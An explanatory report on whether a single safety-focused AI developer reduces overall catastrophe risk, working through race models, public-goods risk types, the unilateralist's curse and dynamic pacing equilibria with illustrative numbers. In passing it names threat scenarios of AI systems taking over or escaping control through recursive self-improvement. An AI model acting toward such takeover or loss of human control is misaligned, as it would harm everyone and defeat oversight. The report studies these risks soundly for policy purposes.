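# One Safety-Minded Developer or Many: Whether a Single Leader Changes the Course of a Powerful Technology

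## The question and the distinctions it needs

A mission-driven developer is an organisation that says it builds a technology to make its arrival safer or more beneficial, and not only for profit or power. The main current examples work on artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, grew out of a 2015 plan for a non-profit laboratory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its mission is to ensure that the world comes safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. Both work at the frontier, meaning the most capable version of a technology that exists at a given time. Other firms and governments want the same technology, and many make no special claim to caution. It is an open question whether one careful developer among many changes the outcome for everyone or only the quality of its own product.

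### The argument in premises

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The company calls this a calculated bet.

1. Others will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. The danger depends on how the builders go about it.
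3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise be in front, and we would stay careful.
4. Our care would lower the danger from other developers' systems too, or make those systems matter less.
5. Our joining would not speed everyone up by enough to cancel the gain.
6. So we should build it, and lead.

A company could be right that it is more careful than its rivals and still leave the world worse off, if careless rivals remain just as dangerous and everyone develops the technology sooner. The short version of the argument usually skips this possibility and goes straight from the claim of greater care to the conclusion.

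In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk, with whom he would co-found it, that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, prints the email. The claim that AI is inevitable combines two ideas, that somebody will build it eventually and that it will arrive at about the same date and be controlled by the same sort of people whatever any one organisation does. The eventual arrival is much easier to defend than the fixed date. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes as Anthropic's chief executive that stopping AI development is infeasible and also undesirable, but he also asks for laws that would slow it down, so he evidently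 thinks the date can change. Belief in inevitability also reinforces itself, because every organisation that enters on the strength of it gives the next one better grounds for believing it.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers' conduct matters. Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed, and that developers change it through the safeguards they put in place, how carefully they train a model, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

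The promise to stay careful is more open to doubt. In November 2015, in emails that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Sceptics question whether such intentions outlast competition. They expect a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals do. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), contains the same worry about the late stages of development. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) that the benefits of safety spread to everyone while the company that pays for it bears the cost alone, so each company has a reason to let others pay. Amodei replies that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead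 for the sake of its mission, though this is the company's own account.

Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work), uses a toy model by Joe Carlsmith to show why this could matter. In the model, safety research extends the range of capability that developers can handle safely, while general AI research pushes the frontier outward. Developers must keep measuring both, and hold back when the frontier is about to leave the safe range. Racing gives researchers less time with systems at each level of capability before the next level arrives, and it also reduces how much developers measure. Defenders of building can cite Blomquist and colleagues, who note that some safety measures need advanced capabilities to work at all. But they add that some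 safety work itself advances capabilities, so the objection about acceleration applies to that work too.

The remaining objection is that a careful leader does not protect anyone from the developers behind it. Whether this is correct depends on what a developer can achieve by being ahead and on how the dangers from several developers combine.

### The lead and the counterfactual effect

A developer's lead is the time the next developer would need to catch up. This report measures it in months rather than test scores because a company with a six-month lead can give up to six months to extra safety work and still be first.

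The value of a month's lead depends on the value of being first. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats a lead as an advantage in a contest for a commercial prize, where each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by a fixed factor. With his illustrative numbers, a year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. That advantage is useful but falls far short of control of the field, since a company one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize with a probability of 55 per cent, compared with a third if all three were level.

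Many technologies have given their pioneers no lasting lead. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the examples of electricity, cars and computers. Some pioneers got rich, but other companies caught up, and every developed country now has all three. The essay contrasts stealth bombers, where America's rivals had somewhat less stealthy planes, with the atomic bomb, which a country either has or does not have. A lead is decisive only when there is a threshold like the one for the bomb. For AI, the candidate is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems in a repeating loop, which could turn a lead of months into one that rivals could never close. The essay adds that if the loop ran that fast, nobody would have time to correct the system at one level before it reached the next, so a lead would matter most when developers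 had the least time to be careful. The essay dates from before GPT-5 and treats this scenario as far-fetched. It looks less far-fetched now that Amodei's proposals of November 2026 for American legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The counterfactual effect of an organisation is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Amodei makes a claim about this effect when he writes that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". A good safety record, even one better than a rival's, is not enough to establish the claim, since rivals might have done some of the same work for commercial reasons. One also has to say where the staff, money and customers would otherwise have gone. The careful company may take a place that a careless one would have filled, or it may simply add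 another competitor. People who argue about such companies often switch between these very different comparisons without noticing.

### Three ways in which risks combine

First-system risk arises when the outcome depends on the first developer to succeed. Similarly, if several electricians are called to one urgent job and the first to arrive does all the wiring, the family's safety depends on that electrician's work.

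Under weakest-link risk, the outcome depends on the least careful developer. If ten tenants share a street door, nine of them gain nothing by locking it when the tenth leaves it open.

Total-effort risk depends on everyone's combined care. If every house in a valley burns coal, a household that switches to a cleaner stove reduces the smoke only by its own share.

These cases come, with one change, from the economics of public goods, which nobody can be kept from enjoying and which one person's use does not diminish. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian credits the scheme to a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer and explains it with the walls of a city. The city's defence may depend on the builders' combined work, on the wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one alone. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett sorts global problems in the same way, into aggregate efforts,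 weakest links and single best efforts. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, lists some of Barrett's examples: one country could build the missile system that diverts an asteroid, every country has to take part before polio disappears, and protecting the ozone layer or the climate takes the efforts of most countries.

In Varian's "best shot" case, the greatest effort protects everyone, whoever makes it. In a technology race, however, the system that counts is the earliest, which may not be the safest. A careful developer therefore protects everyone only if it finishes first and either nobody builds a second system or the first one can defend against those that follow.

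A small calculation shows how much the overall probability of catastrophe depends on the type of risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careless developer has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one 2 per cent. Write *p* for each developer's chance of causing the catastrophe and *q* for its chance of being first. Under first-system risk, the overall probability is the sum of *q* × *p* over all developers. Under weakest-link risk, it is the largest *p*. Under total-effort risk, if each developer adds an independent danger, it is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all developers.

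| Probability of catastrophe | Four careless developers | Three careless, one careful | Three careless, nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-system, all equally likely to be first | 20% | 15.5% | 20% |
| First-system, careful developer certain to be first | does not apply | 2% | does not apply |
| Weakest-link | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Total-effort | 59% | 50% | 49% |

With first-system risk, a single careful leader can be enough, since it removes nine tenths of the danger if it is sure to win. Under weakest-link risk, no amount of its own care helps, because the three careless companies are still there. Under total-effort risk, the effect depends on what would have happened without the careful company. If it replaces a fourth careless company, the risk falls from 59 to 50 per cent. If there would otherwise have been only the three careless companies, its arrival raises the risk slightly,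 from 49 to 50 per cent, because even a careful developer adds some danger.

The table holds everyone's behaviour fixed, so it overstates how much one party's extra effort adds in the total-effort case. Varian lets each party choose its effort *x* to maximise *v* × *P*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *c* × *x*, where *P* is the chance that the shared system works, *v* the value of that to the party and *c* the cost of a unit of effort. Each party then wants a certain total and supplies only what the other has not, so an extra unit of care from one means a unit less from the other. In the extreme, the party with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work and the rest do nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, by contrast, each party matches the other up to its own limit, because effort above the lowest level is wasted. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best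 Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot in laboratory experiments. So a careful developer that cannot protect anyone alone might at least find others willing to match it. I would not rely on this too heavily for AI, though, because Varian's model includes no reward for finishing first.

Frontier AI seems to involve all three kinds of risk. Misuse is largely a weakest-link problem, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon will look for the least guarded model. Amodei hopes that well-built AI will be among the best defences against careless or hostile AI. If he is right, one strong developer could also protect people from other developers' systems. Losing control of an AI that passes a threshold of self-improvement would be a first-system risk. The kind of risk also matters when deciding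 which developer to support. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports numerical tests of a race model in which backing a much more careful competitor reliably helped only when the winner alone could cause the disaster.

### How one developer could change the outcome

There are at least five separate routes, and a company can do good by one while it does harm by another.

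A single developer can change when the technology arrives. Entering the race may bring it sooner, while pacing, or deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, may delay it. In Gan's model, however, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an all-out race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, so an earlier arrival may come with a lower chance of agreement.

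A safety-minded developer can make its own product safer. This is the most direct route and the easiest to observe, but the table above shows that it may have little effect on its own.

A single safety-minded developer can change what its rivals do. Anthropic calls the hopeful version of this a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a company's safety practices to win staff, customers and public trust. For example, they could copy its frontier safety framework, the published rules on which safeguards the company requires at each level of AI capability. A careful company can also have the opposite effect if its success frightens competitors into hurrying.

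A safety-minded developer can change the law. In another essay, Amodei says Anthropic has advocated transparency legislation and export controls on chips. His November proposals go further and would require AI companies to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. A frontier company brings technical knowledge to these debates, but it also has a commercial interest in their outcome.

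Finally, it can change who holds power. According to the emails in Tom's Hardware, Musk feared in 2016 that Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind laboratory could create an "AGI dictatorship". Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. On this view, even a system that never caused an accident would be a disaster in the wrong hands, so a company may move faster and accept more risk of accidents to keep the lead.

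### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions about the date and about rivals' choices, and they sometimes show that an obvious policy can fail. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a model in which limiting companies' computing resources does not always help, and in which more resources can improve safety when there are few competitors. But the modeller has to assume the size of the danger. Experiments can test whether people cut corners under competition or follow a careful leader, but the stakes are small and the players are not running companies.

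Historical cases had real stakes and their outcomes are known, and they are most useful on timing and on who gained power. However, there are few of them, and each technology differs from AI in ways that matter. Records of AI companies cover the organisations in question and show what they released, what they delayed and which rules they adopted. They are the best evidence on product safety, imitation and lobbying. But much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and none of it shows what would have happened if a given company had never existed.

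## How the number of developers changes timing and risk: simple models

A developer that joins a technology race usually makes the first success come sooner and reduces the others' chances of being first. Economists who studied patent races worked out both effects around 1980.

### A race without memory

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined *n* identical firms competing for one prize, which goes entirely to the first to finish. Each firm pays for research that will succeed at an uncertain date. These dates follow an exponential distribution, which makes the race memoryless. A firm with ten years of work behind it has the same chance of succeeding in the coming month as one that has just started.

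If each of *n* firms succeeds at a rate of *h* per year, the whole field succeeds at a rate of *nh*, and the expected wait for the first success is 1/(*nh*) years. A firm's chance of succeeding first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

If each developer had a hypothetical success rate of 0.1 a year, a single developer would need ten years on average, three would need 3.3 years and four would need 2.5 years. Each additional developer brings the expected date forward by less than the one before. The second brings it forward by five years, the fourth by ten months and the fifth by six months. Actual times vary widely around these averages, and even with four developers there is a 14 per cent chance that nobody has succeeded after five years.

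Real firms would change their effort when a rival arrived. In Loury's model, each firm spends less as the number of firms grows, but not by enough to delay the first success. Loury's firms pay all their costs at the start. In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), Lee and Wilde instead assume that firms pay running costs until somebody wins, and each firm then spends more as the number of rivals grows. The ten-month estimate is therefore too high if Loury is right about costs and too low if Lee and Wilde are. In *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz argue for a case in which total research does not depend on the number of firms, so a newcomer would not change the date of the first success.

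### What a careful newcomer gains and costs

Now suppose, again using invented figures, that the fourth developer is careful and its system would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 20 per cent for each of the other three. If only the first system matters, the risk without the fourth developer is 20 per cent. With it, each of the four has an equal chance of being first, and the risk is (5 + 20 + 20 + 20) ÷ 4, or 16.25 per cent. Adding the careful developer therefore lowers the risk by 3.75 percentage points, but the first system arrives ten months sooner.

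Safety researchers and governments could have used those months. If each month of delay would have cut the risk by 0.375 points, losing ten months cancels the 3.75-point reduction from the careful newcomer. If each month would have cut the risk by more than that, the newcomer has increased the overall risk.

The break-even value of a year of delay is *H* × (*P* − *p*), where *H* is the combined success rate of the developers already in the race, *P* is their risk and *p* is the newcomer's risk. In the example, this is 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 points a year. The table applies the formula to fields of different sizes.

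| Careless developers already racing | Risk before and after a careful one joins | How far it brings the date forward | Value of a month's delay that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% → 12.5% | 60 months | 0.125 points |
| 3 | 20% → 16.25% | 10 months | 0.375 points |
| 9 | 20% → 18.5% | 1.3 months | 1.125 points |

The objection about timing is weakest in a crowded field, where a tenth developer has little effect on when the technology arrives, but also little effect on the risk.

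The newcomer's own speed does not appear in the formula. If it works twice as fast as each rival, it wins 40 per cent of the time and lowers the risk to 14 per cent, but it also brings the date forward by sixteen months. Risk falls by six percentage points for sixteen months lost, which is again 0.375 points a month. In a memoryless race, a developer cannot turn a harmful entry into a useful one by building faster, because the time lost rises in proportion to its chance of winning.

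The result is better if the newcomer takes its staff and money from a careless rival. If it replaces one of four careless developers outright, the risk still falls from 20 to 16.25 per cent and the date does not change. Even then, the number of firms may matter. Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the same pool of resources among more firms shifts them toward speed.

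The value of a month's delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to artificial general intelligence, represents safety learning as 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is time and *λ* is the rate of learning, so the danger shrinks by a constant proportion each year. For the newcomer in the example to break even, it would have to shrink by about 22 per cent a year. That rate may seem plausible to someone who thinks researchers can make steady progress on today's systems. But anyone who thinks the useful work can begin only when more capable systems exist will see almost no value in early delay, and will be much happier to see the careful company join.

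### The same newcomer under weakest-link risk

Under weakest-link risk, the newcomer's own care does not reduce the danger, which stays at 20 per cent. Its entry does harm if it speeds up the others. If the three careless developers finish when they would have finished anyway, its entry does not change the risk. But they might copy its methods, or attract more investment because of its success. If they arrive ten months sooner as a result, and each month of delay would have lowered the risk by 0.375 percentage points, the risk is 20 per cent instead of 16.25 per cent.

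Here the newcomer can do good only by making all the others more careful. Suppose that all three come down to 5 per cent, which lowers the total risk by 15 points. If any one of them had refused, the total would not have fallen at all, so each can truthfully claim a counterfactual effect of 15 points. Their claims add up to 45 points, three times the actual reduction. Similarly, when two founders are both indispensable to a company, each can claim the whole of it. The sum can also be too small. While all three developers are still careless, none of them would change the total risk by reforming alone, so their individual effects add up to zero, even though reforming together would remove 15 points of risk.

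Each of several AI companies may be right that the world would be more dangerous without it, even if the group has done less good than their separate claims suggest. To judge the group's effect, we have to compare the world with all of these companies to a world with none of them.

### Where the memoryless race fails

AI developers build on earlier models, data and equipment. *To regulate or not* (2019) therefore describes the race as a number of development rounds that a company has to complete. A company can move through them faster by ignoring safety procedures. A newcomer that starts far behind in such a race barely affects the date of the first success, while one that starts near the front may affect it a great deal. A developer can also hold a lead here, which is impossible in the memoryless race even though some developers are faster than others.

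Loury also assumes that the firms' finishing dates are independent, so that no firm learns from another. This is doubtful for AI companies, which read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. Estimating how much one company has sped up the others, and how many months separate them, requires evidence from their history rather than a model.

A deeper problem with the example is that it treats 5 per cent and 20 per cent as fixed, no matter how many rivals a developer has or how close they are.

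### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. This is a model of first-system risk because the losing teams' precautions don't affect whether the winner's AI is safe.

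A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and with 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The upper limit *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, teams tend to differ in capability by more than any of them could gain by taking more risk. When *μ* is close to zero, teams are almost equally capable, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. In an equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

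Armstrong and colleagues find this equilibrium for three states of knowledge.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all face the same trade-off. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the danger in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team takes full precautions.

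When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. Less capable teams therefore tend to take more risk.

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team wins. Its safety level is *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. If Δ is larger than *e*, the leading team takes full precautions.

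This last result bears most directly on having a leader, and it follows from comparing the second team's payoffs. Suppose the leader has chosen safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team must lower its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes its chance of success, and so its payoff, just below *s* − Δ as well. If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will overtake only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety only as far as Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

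With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so a disaster follows 60 per cent of the time. A rival that undercut the leader would get 0.2. It also gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind, so it has no reason to move. If the lead grows to 0.6, the ratio of lead to enmity is 1.2 and the leader takes full precautions. The rival would have to accept a safety level below 0.4 to win, while the leader's safe success is worth 0.5 to it, so it does better by staying behind.

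People who want a careful company far in front can find support here, since the leader turns its whole lead into safety. But the leader's good character plays no part in this, because all the teams in the model dislike disaster equally and the enmity in the calculation is the second team's. Even a leader that did not care at all who won could keep its safety no higher than 0.2 if a rival 0.2 behind it cared as much as possible.

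The result also assumes that the leader responds to every cut in safety with a cut of its own. Suppose instead that there are only two teams and the leader can commit to complete safety whatever happens. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the second team then wins at a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster is about 20 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when the leader cuts safety to stay first. A third team close behind the second could remove this benefit, because those two would then race each other.

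### More teams, more knowledge, more danger

The chances of disaster below come from putting *μ* = 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

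Adding teams raises the danger in every column. When teams have full knowledge, this happens because the best team's lead shrinks. Its average lead over the second best is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which at *μ* = 2 is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five, and a smaller lead leaves less room for safety. As an exception, adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, five teams produce a disaster 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for two teams. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and all five are seldom weak at once.

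In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, which surprised the researchers. Full knowledge is usually more dangerous than partial knowledge, though it can be safer when *μ* and enmity are both low. In 2013 the researchers thought AI research was close to complete ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. AI companies now publish test scores with each new model, so they know more about each other, but their knowledge is still incomplete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

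In the model, the harm comes from developers knowing who is ahead, so this is not an argument against telling rivals about safety. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

The paper uses these formulas to recommend steering research toward methods in which risk-taking brings little advantage, and building trust between teams to reduce enmity. On the number of teams, the most helpful step it identifies is encouraging them to merge. A founder who starts another company to make the race safer adds a team instead, so the company would need to bring some benefit that the model leaves out, such as new safety techniques that rivals adopt.

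### How far to trust that model

Several of the model's assumptions are open to challenge. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on it, notes that the model gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, so all of them are hurt equally. A developer that expected to escape part of the harm would cut its precautions further. *To regulate or not* assumes instead that the setback falls only on the developer that cut corners, and reports that spreading the harm more widely does not change its main results.

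In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, which makes a lead more reliable than it is in reality. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), capability and speed affect the odds, but chance decides the winner. No lead, whatever its size, guarantees that the front-runner will stay ahead of the laggard, so the simple ratio of lead to enmity no longer applies.

These models also assume that the teams differ only in capability. A mission-driven developer claims to differ in other ways, but those differences may not help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "Saviour's Trap", connected with a "saviour premium" that arises when developers invest different amounts in safety research. Such a trap might occur because a company that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's has an additional reason to build it first. If both companies believe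 this about themselves, they will race harder than if neither did.

Some planners avoid this difficulty by assuming a responsible leader. A *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for making advanced AI safe, includes a scenario in which the leading company's managers will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk that AI systems take over. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk would still depend on how large the company's lead was and how badly the next company wanted to win. The teams in that model choose only once, whereas real companies can watch each other and adjust, as the two firms do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh.

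### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers may make a harmful step more likely even if none of them wants to win. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all care only about the common good. Each can take some step alone, and each estimates the step's value with an independent random error. Suppose the step is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one. The probability that at least one of *n* people makes the mistake and acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1, this is 10 per cent for one person, 41 per cent for five and 65 per cent for ten.

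The most optimistic member of the larger group decides for everybody, and the larger the group, the further that member is likely to be from the truth. This holds even though nobody in the group is more reckless or selfish than the single person, and even if the group's average opinion is very accurate.

One of the paper's examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who saw in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

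The proposed remedy is for each person to hold back enough that the group is no more likely to take a mistaken step than one person would be. People can share their reasons or abide by a vote. Someone who can't consult the others can ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had considered it and declined. In the worked example, the value of the step and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. Each of two people should then act only if they estimate the value at above 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at above 1. A founder who believes the world needs another AI company could likewise ask why other people, just as able and just as worried, had decided not to start one.

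The formula probably exaggerates the danger for AI companies, because their founders read the same arguments and often know each other, so their errors are not independent. If they all share exactly the same error, ten founders are no more likely to go wrong than one. The model also assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it, while a mission-driven developer's whole case is that it matters who builds the technology. The curse therefore fits a decision to publish a dangerous technique much better than a decision to found a fifth company in a field that already has four. One person can publish the technique for everybody, and the harm is roughly the same whoever does it.

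Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress has come from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them, and that a rule of deference might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have done some good by counteracting that pressure. Founders of AI companies, who can raise billions from investors, face little discouragement of that kind.

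The same arithmetic applies to restraint. If a plan needs everyone's participation, any one member can block it, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution with its veto. If each of ten developers independently has a 90 per cent chance of honouring a joint pause, the chance that all ten honour it is only about 35 per cent.

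## When competing developers slow down together: dynamic models

The 90 per cent chance that a developer honours a joint pause was an invented figure. The real chance would depend on what the developer can see of its rivals and on how they would respond if it broke the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models this. The paper was prompted by Amodei's proposal of September 2026 that AI companies pace the frontier, and it examines when two firms that care only about profit would do so without a government forcing them.

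### Two firms and a moving safety line

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A year at full speed adds one unit to its capability. Safety research and institutions make capability safe up to a certain level, the safety line, which rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. A firm can therefore always advance faster than the safety line, and a firm moving at speed *g* keeps pace with it.

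There is no danger while the more capable firm is on or below the line. Once it passes the line, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate of *λ* a year that can grow with the firm's distance past the line. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever of them crossed the line. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because a system that is too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up with it.

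A firm with capability *A* and a rival of capability *B* earns *e*^(*αA* − *βB*) a year, where *α* measures how much the firm's own progress raises its profit and *β* measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. Both discount future profit at rate *r*. Development costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to slow down.

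Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which a firm always moves at full speed, with pacing, in which its speed depends on its position relative to its rival and the safety line. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety line and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are level but above the line, they pause until safety catches up, unless the wait would be so long that they prefer to race. A firm behind its rival always races to catch up.

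The leader may race to some chosen distance above the line before it pauses, and if it is too far above, it may never pause. On the line, a leader willing to let its rival catch up moves at speed *g*, then waits for the follower to close the gap. From there the two pace together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader used its lead to take precautions and still finished first. Here a leader that slows down gives up its lead altogether, because it expects the other firm to slow down too.

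### When pacing pays and when it lasts

This example uses the invented values *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3, *r* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, and assumes that the hazard jumps to a constant *λ* when the frontier passes the line. The two firms start level on the line, and payoffs are in multiples of a year's current profit. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.1 a year and they discount at 0.3, so joint pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year, but the risk of losing everything adds *λ* to the discount rate, so joint racing is worth 1/(0.3 + *λ* − 0.2) = 1/(0.1 + *λ*). Joint pacing is worth more when *λ* exceeds 0.1.

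This comparison alone does not show that pacing is an equilibrium. Suppose *λ* is 0.15 and each firm has to choose one speed at the start and keep it forever. The table gives a firm's payoff for each combination of speeds.

| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 5 | 2 |
| Firm races | 10 | 4 |

Each firm earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 4, although each would get 5 if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

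Firms can avoid a race if they can react to each other. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind starts racing at once, so a firm that breaks away gets 4 from a joint race instead of 10 from racing alone. Each firm gets 5 if both stay slow, so neither breaks away. The threat of a race keeps both firms slow. If a developer promised to stay slow no matter what its rival did, it would remove that threat, and its rival could get 10 by racing.

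Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the hazard. The lower one is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 0.1 in the example, and the upper one is (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.25.

When the hazard is below 0.1, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. A firm that races from the start is guaranteed at least the joint-racing payoff, because its rival can never get ahead of it. At a hazard of 0.05 this payoff is 6.7, so no response from a careful rival could make the firm accept the payoff of 5 from permanent joint pacing.

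Between 0.1 and 0.25, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If a firm believes its rival will race regardless, slowing down is pointless because the danger depends on the frontier, which the rival would then hold. Even a small lead may not help. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced on, a small loss but enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit.

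Above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless is not. A firm with a lead would then rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because a short period of safety is worth more to it than the part of its lead it gives up.

These are high hazards. Both firms still race at 0.09 a year, which gives them a 59 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. Self-interest makes them slow down only when disaster is likely to happen before they have collected most of their profits.

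How early the firms start pacing also matters. At a hazard of 0.15, two firms that are level and above the line would pause for safety to catch up only if it took less than about a year. Racing past the line for a year would open a gap of that size. If they race for longer, each prefers to continue, although both would have been better off pacing from the beginning.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1. A safety-minded developer whose research raised *g* for everyone could therefore make a profit-seeking rival willing to pace. The model takes *g* as given, so it can't show whether any developer could do this.

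### Hidden progress

AI companies usually have unreleased models in internal use. In another version of the dynamic model, each firm releases a system only after a fixed lag *L*, which is when its rival learns of it. A firm that secretly stops pacing can build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival responds. The rival will race when it finds out, but it can't close the gap because both firms are then at full speed.

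At a hazard of 0.15, breaking away is worth 10 − 6*e*^(−0.1*L*). This is 4 if the rival notices immediately and passes 5, the value of joint pacing, when the lag *L* reaches 1.8 years. The table gives the longest lag at which joint pacing can be sustained for several hazards, with the other values unchanged.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster within five years of racing | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
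|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 33% | 5.6 | none |
| 0.12 | 45% | 4.5 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 53% | 4.0 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 63% | 3.3 | 55 months |
| 0.30 | 78% | 2.5 | any lag |

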